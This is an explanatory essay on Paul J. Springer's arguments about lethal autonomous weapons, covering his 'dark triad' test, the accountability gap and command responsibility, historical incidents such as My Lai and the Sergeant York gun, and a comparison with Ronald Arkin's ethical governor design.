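# Paul J. Springer on the ethics and law of lethal autonomous weapons

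## Who Springer is and which weapons he objects to

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Paul J. Springer, an American military historian, argues that such weapons can kill unlawfully with no one accountable, that they strain the laws of armed conflict (the rules on how war may be fought, also called international humanitarian law), and that they make war easier to start. He objects to one combination of properties rather than to all robots in war, so his argument depends largely on whether that combination can be used to separate the weapons he opposes from those he accepts.

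Springer teaches at the Air Command and Staff College, the US Air Force's school for mid-career officers in Alabama. His earlier subject was prisoners of war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's profile, *Paul J. Springer*, lists among his books *America's Captives* (2010), on prisoners of war, and *Transforming Civil War Prisons: Lincoln, Lieber, and the Laws of War* (2014). Francis Lieber, a jurist, drafted the code of conduct that Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863. When Springer left West Point for an Air Force school, his old dissertation adviser told him to find topics the Air Force cared about, and military robots became one of them.

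*Military Robots and Drones* (Springer, 2013) is a reference handbook for students, with sections on autonomous robots and lethal force and on robots and the laws of war. In a review of the same title, the librarian Slack found its treatment of deadly force fair. Springer took a side five years later in *Outsourcing War to Machines* (2018), which its publisher describes as an argument for limits on military robots "before it is too late". The book gives law and morality a chapter each, "Robot Lawyers" and "Morality for Machines?".

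The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, notes that Springer's opinions are not the policy of the Air Force, the Defense Department or his college. Three short sources give his views in his own words: the preface to the 2018 book; *AI on the Battlefield?*, a US Army War College podcast with the strategy professor Jacqueline Whitt (Springer and Whitt, 2020); and the slides of a public lecture advertised for September 2015 (FPRI, 2015).

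### Autonomy and the revolution in military affairs

Springer defines autonomy by how much a machine decides. A fully autonomous machine receives no further instructions after it is programmed, and acts on that programming and on what it senses. A fully autonomous weapon, he told Whitt, can choose "when, where and how to engage in lethal activity". The Pentagon's 2012 directive is looser and, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, covers any weapon system that can "select and engage targets" after activation without further intervention by an operator. In practice, Springer uses "autonomous" much as the Pentagon does. His own definition, read literally, would exclude most of his examples, since a person decides where to place an air defense battery and when to switch it on.

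Springer also thinks that robots amount to a revolution in military affairs, which he defined in *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* as an innovation in technology, doctrine or strategy that changes warfare so deeply that its earlier conventions become obsolete. The slides illustrate this with sieges. Calais held out for twelve months in 1346–47 and Rouen for six in 1418–19. Then gunpowder artillery matured, and Harfleur fell in 17 days (1449), Bayeux in 16 (1450) and Blaye in five (1451). Engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a low fortress with angled bastions built to withstand cannon, and sieges grew long again, lasting seven months at Haarlem in 1572–73 and twelve at Leyden soon after.

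In the podcast, Springer traced the modern system of sovereign states to changes in 17th-century warfare that forced people to rethink their norms. He argued that robots are now forcing them to do so again, so "the old paradigms don't apply".

The siege figures are good evidence that a new weapon can wreck a way of fighting within a generation or two, and that a counter may eventually restore something like the old balance. But they don't show whether the rules about whom an army may kill changed in the same way. Springer's claim about the law therefore depends on his separate argument that nobody can hold a machine accountable as one holds a soldier accountable.

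### The dark triad

Springer uses "dark triad" for a machine that is fully autonomous, lethal and offensive in intent. He told Whitt that he is "perfectly comfortable" with a machine that has any two of these properties, but he gets nervous when it has all three.

| System | Autonomous | Lethal | Offensive | By Springer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk | Yes | No | No | Acceptable |
| Patriot, ship guns, Iron Dome | Yes | Yes | No | Acceptable |
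| Remotely piloted aircraft | No | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| LOCAAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dark triad |

The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a large surveillance aircraft that flies itself over very long distances, without a remote pilot at the controls. It carries sensors but no weapons, so the aircraft itself kills nobody, although people may use its images to plan an attack.

The air defense systems do fire by themselves. Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile battery, has a fully autonomous mode. The close-in guns on warships are a last defense against incoming missiles. A land version, which Springer likes to describe as "R2-D2 with a Gatling gun strapped to him", shoots down mortar rounds and small rockets. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and intercepts only those likely to hit populated areas. Springer accepts these systems largely because no human could track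 the targets and choose among them in the time available.

Remotely piloted aircraft are lethal and often offensive, but a human flies them from a distance and decides when to fire. Springer did not classify them in the podcast, so their place in the table is an inference from his rule. Passing his test does not imply his approval, since he thinks these aircraft have already made presidents more willing to order strikes.

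Springer's example of a weapon with all three properties is LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American project of the 1990s. It was a flying anti-tank weapon meant to search for Soviet-designed vehicles. By Springer's account, it would fire several rounds at what it found and then use its own body as the last round. It worked badly because it lacked the processing power to remember which targets it had already struck, so it kept hitting the same ones. He added that 25 years of progress in computing had removed that obstacle. He said of the whole class, "We have designed but not fielded those systems."

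### Where the line gives way

"Autonomous" and "lethal" describe what a machine can do, while "offensive" usually describes how someone uses it. An invaded army could release a weapon like LOCAAS over the attacker's tank columns. That would ordinarily count as defense, yet the weapon would behave exactly as it would if the army were the invader.

Springer first calls the third property "offensive intent", then describes his concern as a capability "to go seek targets and kill them". The second version is better because it describes the machine. A gun that guards one ship monitors a small volume of air for a narrow class of fast objects. A weapon that searches for targets will cross ground its operators have not seen, and may encounter things its designers did not plan for. Jules Hurst gives a technical reason to care about this difference in a collection on autonomy that the Modern War Institute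 at West Point assembled in 2025. He writes that machine-learning software recognizes patterns reliably only in conditions that resemble its training, and lacks the context to detect a mistake and stop repeating it. On this reading, Springer draws his line between weapons that guard and weapons that search for targets, a distinction that has some merit.

Allowing weapons that guard still permits some that kill the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. Patriot is clearly a guarding weapon, but it engages crewed aircraft as well as missiles. The Tornado case is also difficult because humans took part in the decision. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers at the console, who had very little time,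 accepted the classification.

Israel's Harpy is a more direct problem for Springer's 2018 claim that no nation had yet fielded a fully autonomous platform with permission to make lethal decisions in anything but a defensive role. Harpy is a small explosive drone that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its programming. It dates from around 1990, and Israel has exported it to several countries, including China. Whoever launches it picks the area and the type of target, but no person picks the particular radar. It is designed to destroy an enemy's air defenses, which is normally the first step in an attack.

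Springer uses LOCAAS as his model of the dark triad, and LOCAAS, like Harpy, hunted equipment. He therefore can't exclude Harpy on the grounds that it targets radars and that any harm to people beside them is incidental. If LOCAAS belongs in the triad, so does Harpy, and his 2018 statement is wrong. His 2020 remark is easier to defend if by "we" he meant the United States. Including Harpy means that armies have owned at least one weapon of the kind he fears for three decades. Its history offers little reassurance about weapons that would have to tell a fighter from a farmer, though, because a radar of a known type that can be detected by its transmissions is about the easiest kind of target to identify.

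### A human in the decision

As a remedy, Springer says, "I like having a human involved in the ultimate decision to take lives." His reason is that nobody can punish a machine for a mistake. He states this as a preference rather than a draft rule, and it conflicts slightly with his acceptance of Patriot in autonomous mode, where a machine may make that decision.

Ban advocates and many states use a more demanding standard, meaningful human control, under which a person must have real control over each use of force. The word "meaningful" is meant for cases like the Tornado. A soldier who approves a computer's proposal with seconds to think and no independent way to check it is involved in the decision but may not control it. Legal writers have also built on the phrase. For example, *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, a doctoral thesis by Akkus (2020), covers only weapons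 that lack meaningful human control. Springer's reason for wanting a human involved fits this standard better than his wording does, because it would hardly be fair to punish someone for a killing they had no real chance to prevent.

The US Department of Defense sets a different standard in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander who understands a weapon, chooses where and when to use it, and releases it may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists three such policy formulas used by Australia's coalition partners, the first of which is the American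 one.

The directive therefore does not ban the dark triad. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system and only sets requirements. These include testing under realistic conditions. According to the text in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would exempt Global Hawk, as Springer does. It also excludes mines, which kill without a human decision but stay where they are placed.

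The wording has been open to revision since June 5, 2026, when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in a letter (Gallego, 2026) that a hasty revision could weaken the existing safeguards, which include limits on where a weapon may operate and a means of stopping it. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill does not specify what that judgment would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* pointed out. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline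 passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text since.

### What armies have used since

Whitt asked Springer which part of the triad was furthest from military planning. He chose autonomy, because armed forces like to control their own operations and are reluctant to hand that control to a machine. But he worried that the tactical advantages would tempt them to field autonomous systems before they had thought through the law and the morality.

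The first half of that answer has held up poorly, at least in the United States. In September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a plan for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. But its mission is less focused on autonomy than its name suggests. The memo she obtained refers to large numbers of cheap "unmanned capabilities", a term that also covers remotely piloted drones. The command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants many uncrewed weapons, but weaker evidence that generals no longer want to keep control of them.

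Reports of use in combat need the same care, because investigators can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person or the software picked the target. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, wrote that armed forces had recently used lethal autonomous weapons in Gaza, Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. If that is correct, Springer's dark triad was in use in four conflicts within a few years of his podcast. In Libya's case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that one side had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that can strike without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that it had killed anybody on its own.

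The largest test is Ukraine, where Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, writing in the same Modern War Institute collection, describe an "accelerating autonomous arms race." Much of the autonomy on small attack drones there has been terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone toward the front and marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software then tracks that vehicle during the final approach, after jamming has cut the radio link. Because a person chose the target, the drone is lethal and offensive but not autonomous in the sense that matters to Springer.

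Such a drone may not remain acceptable. Tan observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires a human in the process. On such a weapon, the first property in Springer's triad is a setting, and a unit that keeps losing drones to jamming has an obvious reason to change it.

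## Who answers when a machine kills unlawfully

Suppose a unit does change that setting, and its drone destroys a minibus full of civilians because the software mistook it for an armored vehicle. Springer doubts that anyone could properly answer for those deaths. When an unlawful killing occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible, the problem is usually called the accountability gap.

In the podcast, Springer and Whitt touch on the problem several times, and Springer's remarks add up to an argument in four steps:

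1. Nothing can make good a wrongful death.
2. Nobody can punish a machine, or hold it accountable, for a mistake.
3. It may be impossible to hold a commander accountable for a misbehaving robot in the way one would for a misbehaving enlisted soldier. (Springer says only that he is "not sure" it can be done.)
4. The existing legal and moral framework therefore fails for these weapons.

The first step is true of every killing in war, since a soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake also causes a death that no court can undo. The permanence of death explains why mistakes matter so much, but not why a machine's mistakes are worse than a soldier's.

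The second step is also true, but nobody can punish a rifle either, and a rifle creates no accountability gap, because the person who fires it is responsible. A party can be responsible even when nobody can punish it, but Springer treats "nobody can punish it" and "nobody is responsible" as nearly the same claim. A general who orders a massacre and dies before his trial is still responsible, and a state can owe reparations for a bombing even though it can't be imprisoned. The machine's immunity to punishment therefore matters only if the machine has replaced the person who would otherwise have been responsible. Whether it has depends on the third step, which Springer offers as a doubt and hardly argues for.

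### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already argued for it in his 2007 paper "Killer Robots". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits him with the fullest version of the objection that these weapons leave no appropriate subject of punishment. Cantrell's 2019 philosophy thesis, *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, opposes a ban but sets out Sparrow's reasoning in detail.

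Sparrow considers blaming the programmers, the commanders and the machine, and rejects each option. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army took that risk knowingly. An autonomous system may also, by definition, make choices its programmers did not predict. Commanders accept the risk when they send the weapon out, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame them for deaths that follow from the machine's own choice of target. The machine cannot be punished, in his view, because punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer and a machine cannot suffer. He concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons at all.

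Cantrell agrees with Sparrow about programmers but not about commanders. He argues that American military culture makes commanders responsible for the people and equipment under them, and that an autonomous weapon is one more piece of equipment. This describes military practice well, since navies routinely remove captains whose ships run aground while the captain is asleep. But losing a command is very different from being convicted of killing civilians, and Sparrow's objection is about whether that kind of blame would be fair.

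Sparrow later conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the responsibility argument is controversial and probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one most people use for weapons. He writes that some of the "autonomous" weapons then in early development seemed likely to have no agency, so they arguably just transmit the intentions of whoever orders their use. The article describes a spectrum from land mines to human beings and places the problem of responsibility toward the human end.

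That concession weakens Springer's argument more than Sparrow's. LOCAAS, Springer's model of the dark triad, was simple enough to be classed close to land mines. If it had killed civilians, the officer who launched it could not have blamed a decision made by the weapon.

### Command responsibility

Springer's comparison with an enlisted soldier points to the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, even if the commanders gave no order. The best-known modern version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The United States has not joined the court, but the doctrine's main elements are similar elsewhere.

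The prosecution must first prove that a subordinate committed a crime, a requirement that is very hard to apply to a machine. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, such as intent to attack civilians, and software has no state of mind that a court would recognize. When the drone hits the minibus, there may therefore be no underlying crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

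The commander must also have had effective control over the subordinate, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime. Before launch, a commander may have more control over a weapon than over a platoon, because the commander can limit where it operates, what it targets and how long it runs. But if jamming cuts the link after launch, the commander may have no control left.

Command responsibility also requires that the commander knew, or should have known, that subordinates were committing crimes or were about to. Among soldiers, the warning signs are earlier abuses, threats or a breakdown of discipline, whereas for a weapon they are test results and reports of past errors, which an officer in the field may never have seen. Even an officer who knows that the software misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand does not know when it is about to make that mistake.

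Finally, command responsibility requires that the commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to have the offender punished. A commander can ground an autonomous weapon and report the fault, which may prevent another death, but there is no offender to hand over for trial.

So Springer is right to doubt that this doctrine covers robots. But it falls short here because it is meant for subordinates who have wills of their own.

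### My Lai

The doctrine can also fail when the subordinates are human, as Springer's example shows. On March 16, 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Springer's summary is roughly right. He put the dead at 400 and said that Lieutenant William Calley, who led the massacre, spent only a few years under house arrest. Army investigators put the toll at 347, while the Vietnamese memorial lists 504 names. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 civilians and sentenced him to life in prison. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest within days, and later reviews cut the sentence to 20 years and then to ten. Calley left custody in 1974 after serving about three and a half years, most of it in his own quarters.

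Nobody else was convicted. Calley's superior, Captain Ernest Medina, stood trial, and the judge told the jury that it could hold Medina responsible as a commander only if he actually knew his men were killing civilians. That is harder to prove than that he should have known, and the jury acquitted him.

Springer infers that if armies struggle to hold people accountable for a massacre, they have little hope of holding anyone accountable when a malfunctioning machine carries one out. But suspects were easy to find at My Lai. Officers covered up the killings for more than a year, and much of the American public sympathized with Calley. The case is good evidence that having a human to prosecute does very little to guarantee accountability, which weakens Springer's contrast between soldiers and machines. It supports the contrast in one respect, because the court publicly found that a named man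 had murdered 22 people, and no trial of a machine could produce such a finding.

### Other ways to assign responsibility

A prosecutor can treat the drone as a weapon rather than a subordinate. An officer who releases it over a town knowing that it can't tell a minibus from an armored vehicle is then the attacker. There is a precedent involving much cruder technology. In 1995 Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb with cluster warheads too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him. Martić could not have known where each bomblet would land, and this counted against him. The case is a strong reply to Sparrow because it shows that unpredictability can be a reason to blame the person who chose the weapon.

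Direct liability works less well for carelessness. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for some unlawful attacks, but most lawyers read the Rome Statute as generally requiring more. National military law can cover some of these cases; American courts-martial, for example, can try involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty. But if the officer took proper care and the weapon had passed serious tests, there may be no offense.

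Deadly mistakes can go without criminal charges even when no robot is involved. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members administratively but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to attack a hospital.

Suing the manufacturer is another option, but a poor one in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A contractor that had disclosed the drone's error rate would have a strong defense.

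Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published with a Harvard Law School clinic, made these obstacles central to the case against autonomous weapons. The clinic's summary warns that without accountability there would be no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims. The report found that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees adequate accountability" for the individuals involved, as quoted in JURIST's *HRW concerned over accountability for fully autonomous weapons* (2015). This claim is more careful than Springer's because it allows that some people might be convicted. But a guarantee is a very high standard, which the law did not meet at My Lai or Kunduz.

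State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. Under a rule that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is liable for violations of the laws of war by its armed forces, and nobody has to prove which officer was at fault. But it is hard to make the state pay. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability. A similar payment for the minibus would give the families some compensation after eight years, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that a person should answer for the deaths.

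### The gun in South Africa

An official inquiry can at least find out what happened. Springer's other example involves an inquiry, though his story probably combines two separate stories. In his version, South African officers gathered about ten years before the podcast to watch an autonomous air defense gun shoot down drones. The gun turned toward the bleachers and fired because it had locked onto a portable toilet's fan, which was spinning at the same rate as the drones' machinery.

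A South African air defense gun did kill people, at the Lohatlha training center on October 12, 2007. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defense minister told parliament that eight guns were firing at ground targets during an exercise when one stopped. Technicians repaired it, but when its crew resumed firing, it swung to the left and hit the crews of the other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. This official account includes no demonstration, drones or toilet.

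The fan story involves the Sergeant York, or DIVAD, a computer-aimed antiaircraft gun that the US Army tested in the early 1980s. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) reported that one locked onto a latrine fan during a test, and that the manufacturer, Ford, asked the reporter who broke the story to call it a "building fan" or "exhaust fan". The spectators seem to come from a separate incident. Defense Media Network's *DIVAD Wasn't a 'Cure All,' After All* describes a Sergeant York swinging its guns toward visitors, some of whom suffered minor injuries as they ran for cover. Both stories need caution, because Adam (1987) cites them in *The Sergeant York gun* when warning that not everything published about the weapon was necessarily true.

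| | Springer's version | Lohatlha | Sergeant York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Demonstration | Live-fire training | Tests and a demonstration |
| Intended target | Drones | Ground targets | Aerial targets |
| People in danger | Military leaders | Other gun crews | Visitors |
| Explanation | Toilet fan | Broken mechanical part | Latrine fan, in a separate test |
| Fired at people | Yes | Yes | Not in these accounts |

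Lohatlha is a poor example of a machine choosing the wrong target. Lekota said that the guns were on manual that day, with the crews aiming them and clamping the barrels in place. The gun's other mode used computerized safety boundaries. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that a board of inquiry and the police had both ruled out a software fault in January 2008. A connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Suspicion of the software has lasted anyway, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025) still says that people believed a software error caused the accident, though it also mentions a possible mechanical failure.

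Springer's narrower point, that a gun cannot understand that it is wrong to shoot through its own side, doesn't depend on the Lohatlha story. But he also uses the story to suggest that we have ways to account for human failures and lack them for machines, and Lohatlha is evidence against that. The inquiry identified the part that broke and learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board found no human negligence. Richard Young, a defense technology executive, disagreed, telling Engelbrecht that the available information suggested the crew's gun lacked the end-stops that should have kept it from swinging outside its arc. A court could test these specific claims about people and companies.

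An inquiry into the minibus might be harder. Sparrow's definition of an autonomous weapon includes uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. If the drone's software learned to recognize vehicles from examples, investigators might find no fault comparable to a broken pin.

### Whether armies choose the gap

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. It warns that leaders will treat confidence scores and validation procedures as a "moral car wash", so that a killing feels technically authorized and nobody has to take responsibility for it.

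The Sergeant York fits this description, although it never went to war. According to Washington Monthly, the board that approved production was not told about the gun's failures. The Army waived a contract requirement to accept the first vehicles, then tested one against a helicopter drone carrying four radar amplifiers. If a Sergeant York had later shot down an airliner, investigators could have found a long series of human decisions behind it, but they would have had difficulty dividing the blame among so many people.

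Writers still disagree about whether the machine decides anything. In *War Without Oversight* (2025), Paddy Walker describes autonomous weapons as handing the decision to kill to a computer. Hamilton and Wood, in *Book Review*, published by the Australian Army's research center, object that practitioners see the weapon as carrying out the commander's decision to deploy it, within a range of behavior that the people who developed it and trained with it have accepted. Hamilton and Wood also complain that Walker does not provide the legal analysis needed to show that existing law is insufficient.

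The practitioners' view seems right for most current weapons, but it only works if somebody has defined that range and the commander understands it. An army could require a named officer to certify both before each deployment. An officer who signed carelessly would then have committed an offense, and prosecutors would not need to prove that the machine had a guilty mind. If everyone had been careful and the drone still hit the minibus, the state could owe compensation, but perhaps nobody would deserve punishment.

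## Springer and Ronald Arkin on whether machines can obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, believes that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The US Army funded much of his research on the subject. If the weapons did obey the law more often, fewer deaths would fall into the accountability gap, although the gap would still exist. Springer thinks that people still have better judgment in the hardest cases.

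Springer does not mention Arkin in the podcast, and his 2013 handbook has biographical sketches of Isaac Asimov, Barack Obama and others, but not of Arkin. This comparison therefore draws on positions the two men published separately.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The main text is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rule. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and when in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. They must also spare enemy fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered, are prisoners, or are too badly hurt to defend themselves.

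Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker may therefore kill civilians knowingly, within limits. The law has no formula for comparing, say, the military value of destroying a bridge with the lives of the family living beside it, so the commander has to judge. The commander must also choose the means that will harm the fewest civilians.

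In his 2015 essay on military history, Springer describes proportionality as a limit on escalation, which should stop a state from answering a border incursion with a nuclear strike. Governments make that decision, so his description is little help in judging whether a weapon can comply with the rule on civilian harm. His version of distinction is closer to the treaty. He says a weapon could count as indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific person, vehicle or unit. In the same essay, he imagines a robot that uses facial recognition to hunt down and kill one individual. He finds this robot frightening, but it would easily pass his test if the recognition worked.

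### Arkin's case against the human soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin starts with how badly people behave in war. He relies on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq.

| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
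| Did not agree they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10 percent admitted to mistreating noncombatants, 17 percent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people, and losing a team member was also associated with more violations.

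These figures are alarming and support Arkin's claim that anger matters, but they don't give a rate of war crimes to compare with a machine's error rate. The 10 percent had damaged property unnecessarily, or had hit or kicked someone, which is very different from killing a civilian.

Arkin argues that a robot could avoid many of these failings. It has no anger or fear, and it does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. He expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them.

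He adds that people under stress tend to ignore information that contradicts what they expect, and gives the *Vincennes* as an example. Its crew believed that the approaching Iranian airliner was an attacker and reported that it was descending, while the ship's computer showed it climbing. This is good evidence for Arkin, but the case of the British Tornado is equally good evidence against him, because there the computer was wrong and the soldiers believed it.

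A bigger problem is that a robot can risk destruction because nobody is on board, and a remotely piloted aircraft, which Springer's test already allows, has the same advantage. Arkin replies that people abuse remote weapons too, and that distance can numb operators to killing. That may be true, but then he should compare his robot with a drone pilot in Nevada as well as with a frightened infantryman in Iraq.

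A machine without emotion would also lack mercy. At My Lai, some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his aircraft between the troops and fleeing villagers. Arkin counts reluctance to fire as a military failing, citing a claim that only 15 percent of American infantrymen in one Second World War sample had fired at the enemy. Historians have since questioned that number, but the same reluctance may have saved civilians. In the podcast with Whitt, Springer feared machines that "will do exactly what they're told", a danger Arkin would address by building a machine that can refuse orders.

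### The ethical governor

Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) sets out a design for what its publisher calls an "artificial conscience". The best-known part is the ethical governor, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and works in five steps:

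1. **Sensing.** Recognition software labels each object, for example as a combatant, and gives a degree of certainty. People set the minimum certainty before the mission.
2. **Evidence.** The governor turns the labels, the robot's position and the mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital.
3. **Prohibitions.** It checks these statements against coded rules from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
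4. **Obligation.** It also blocks a lawful attack unless an active rule requires one, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. **Proportionality.** It tries different weapons and release points, estimates the damage from each, and picks the least harmful one that will work. If every option would do too much harm for the target's importance, it blocks the attack.

After blocking an attack, the governor reports which rule was responsible, and the robot carries on with its mission.

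Park's *Ronald C. Arkin* describes three other components of Arkin's design. Ethical behavioral control limits the actions that the robot can propose. The ethical adaptor reviews what happened afterward and updates the constraints. Arkin's team modeled it partly on guilt, although the design leaves out anger. The responsibility advisor identifies the people who accept responsibility before a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype and discusses what happens when operators override the system. Overrides matter because an officer who wants an unlawful attack may be able to use one to get around the machine's refusal.

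Arkin and two colleagues tested the governor in a computer simulation of an uncrewed aircraft carrying missiles and bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as protected cultural property, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, though it might kill the people in the taxi.

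The simulation showed that software can apply a small set of rules to facts it already has. The researchers assumed that accurate identification was possible, so they did not show that a robot can establish those facts. The researchers also invented the figures for the weapons' effects and for acceptable damage. Arkin later described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was far from ready for the field.

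Even so, a governor might have helped at Kunduz if it could have checked the target against the list of protected sites. Médecins Sans Frontières had given the hospital's coordinates to the military, but the crew had taken off without the list.

Proportionality is harder to program. In the prototype, each target had a rating for military importance from one to five, and a table gave the collateral damage allowed at each level, which was high for a target rated five. People therefore made the moral judgment when they filled in the table and rated the target, and the software looked up the result. In comments published with Park's summary, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston doubts that anyone can reduce the laws of war to "programmable formulae". His colleague Sarah Knuckey points out that lawyers themselves disagree about what distinction means.

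Arkin acknowledged part of this in UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, where he wrote that ethical rules are usually abstract, open to interpretation and liable to conflict. He estimated that battlefield use of ethical autonomy was "likely a decade or two away", or between about 2027 and 2037.

### A fighter who may be surrendering

Suppose a fighter climbs out of a trench with one hand raised and the other pressed to his side. His rifle is on the ground two meters away. He may be holding a wound or reaching for a grenade.

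Arkin thinks a nearby soldier, who perhaps lost a friend that morning, may well shoot an enemy who has surrendered or is wounded. A robot can wait, since its owner risks losing only the robot. If the enemy is a known target, the governor's program has the robot treat him as a noncombatant and call friendly forces to take him prisoner. But the program relies on another source to establish that he has surrendered. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin lists recognizing people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges" that remain.

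Springer concedes that machines react faster than people and have senses that people lack. He also thinks they could match faces to identities better than people, because many of the things that confuse us don't affect them. But he says people are much better at reading expressions. He did not discuss surrender, but his view suggests that a person might see pain or terror in the fighter's face where a machine would detect only one raised hand.

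Facial expressions are a weaker guide than Springer implies. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. A soldier who trusts his reading of a stranger's face could easily be wrong. People do better when they can also consider the stranger's voice, his movements and what just happened to the others in his trench.

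The robot's ability to wait is probably more useful than being better at reading faces, but only when the situation allows it to wait. If friendly soldiers are within range of a grenade, holding fire puts them at risk. A small explosive drone with a few minutes of battery left can't stay to guard a prisoner, and its commander may prefer to use it before the battery runs out.

A case from Ukraine supports Springer's view. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut pleaded with the operators of a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera. They understood him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines. A programmer might have anticipated a white flag but would have struggled to anticipate this whole exchange.

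### The dispute over distinction

Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that fully autonomous weapons probably couldn't comply reliably with the law, because reason and judgment are so difficult to program. The military ethicist Nathan Wood thinks this kind of criticism misunderstands the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), he argues that distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. Rifles and bombs can't tell civilians from combatants, and the law doesn't require them to. A commander who knows an autonomous weapon's weaknesses can use it where they don't matter much, such as against tanks in an area without farm machinery.

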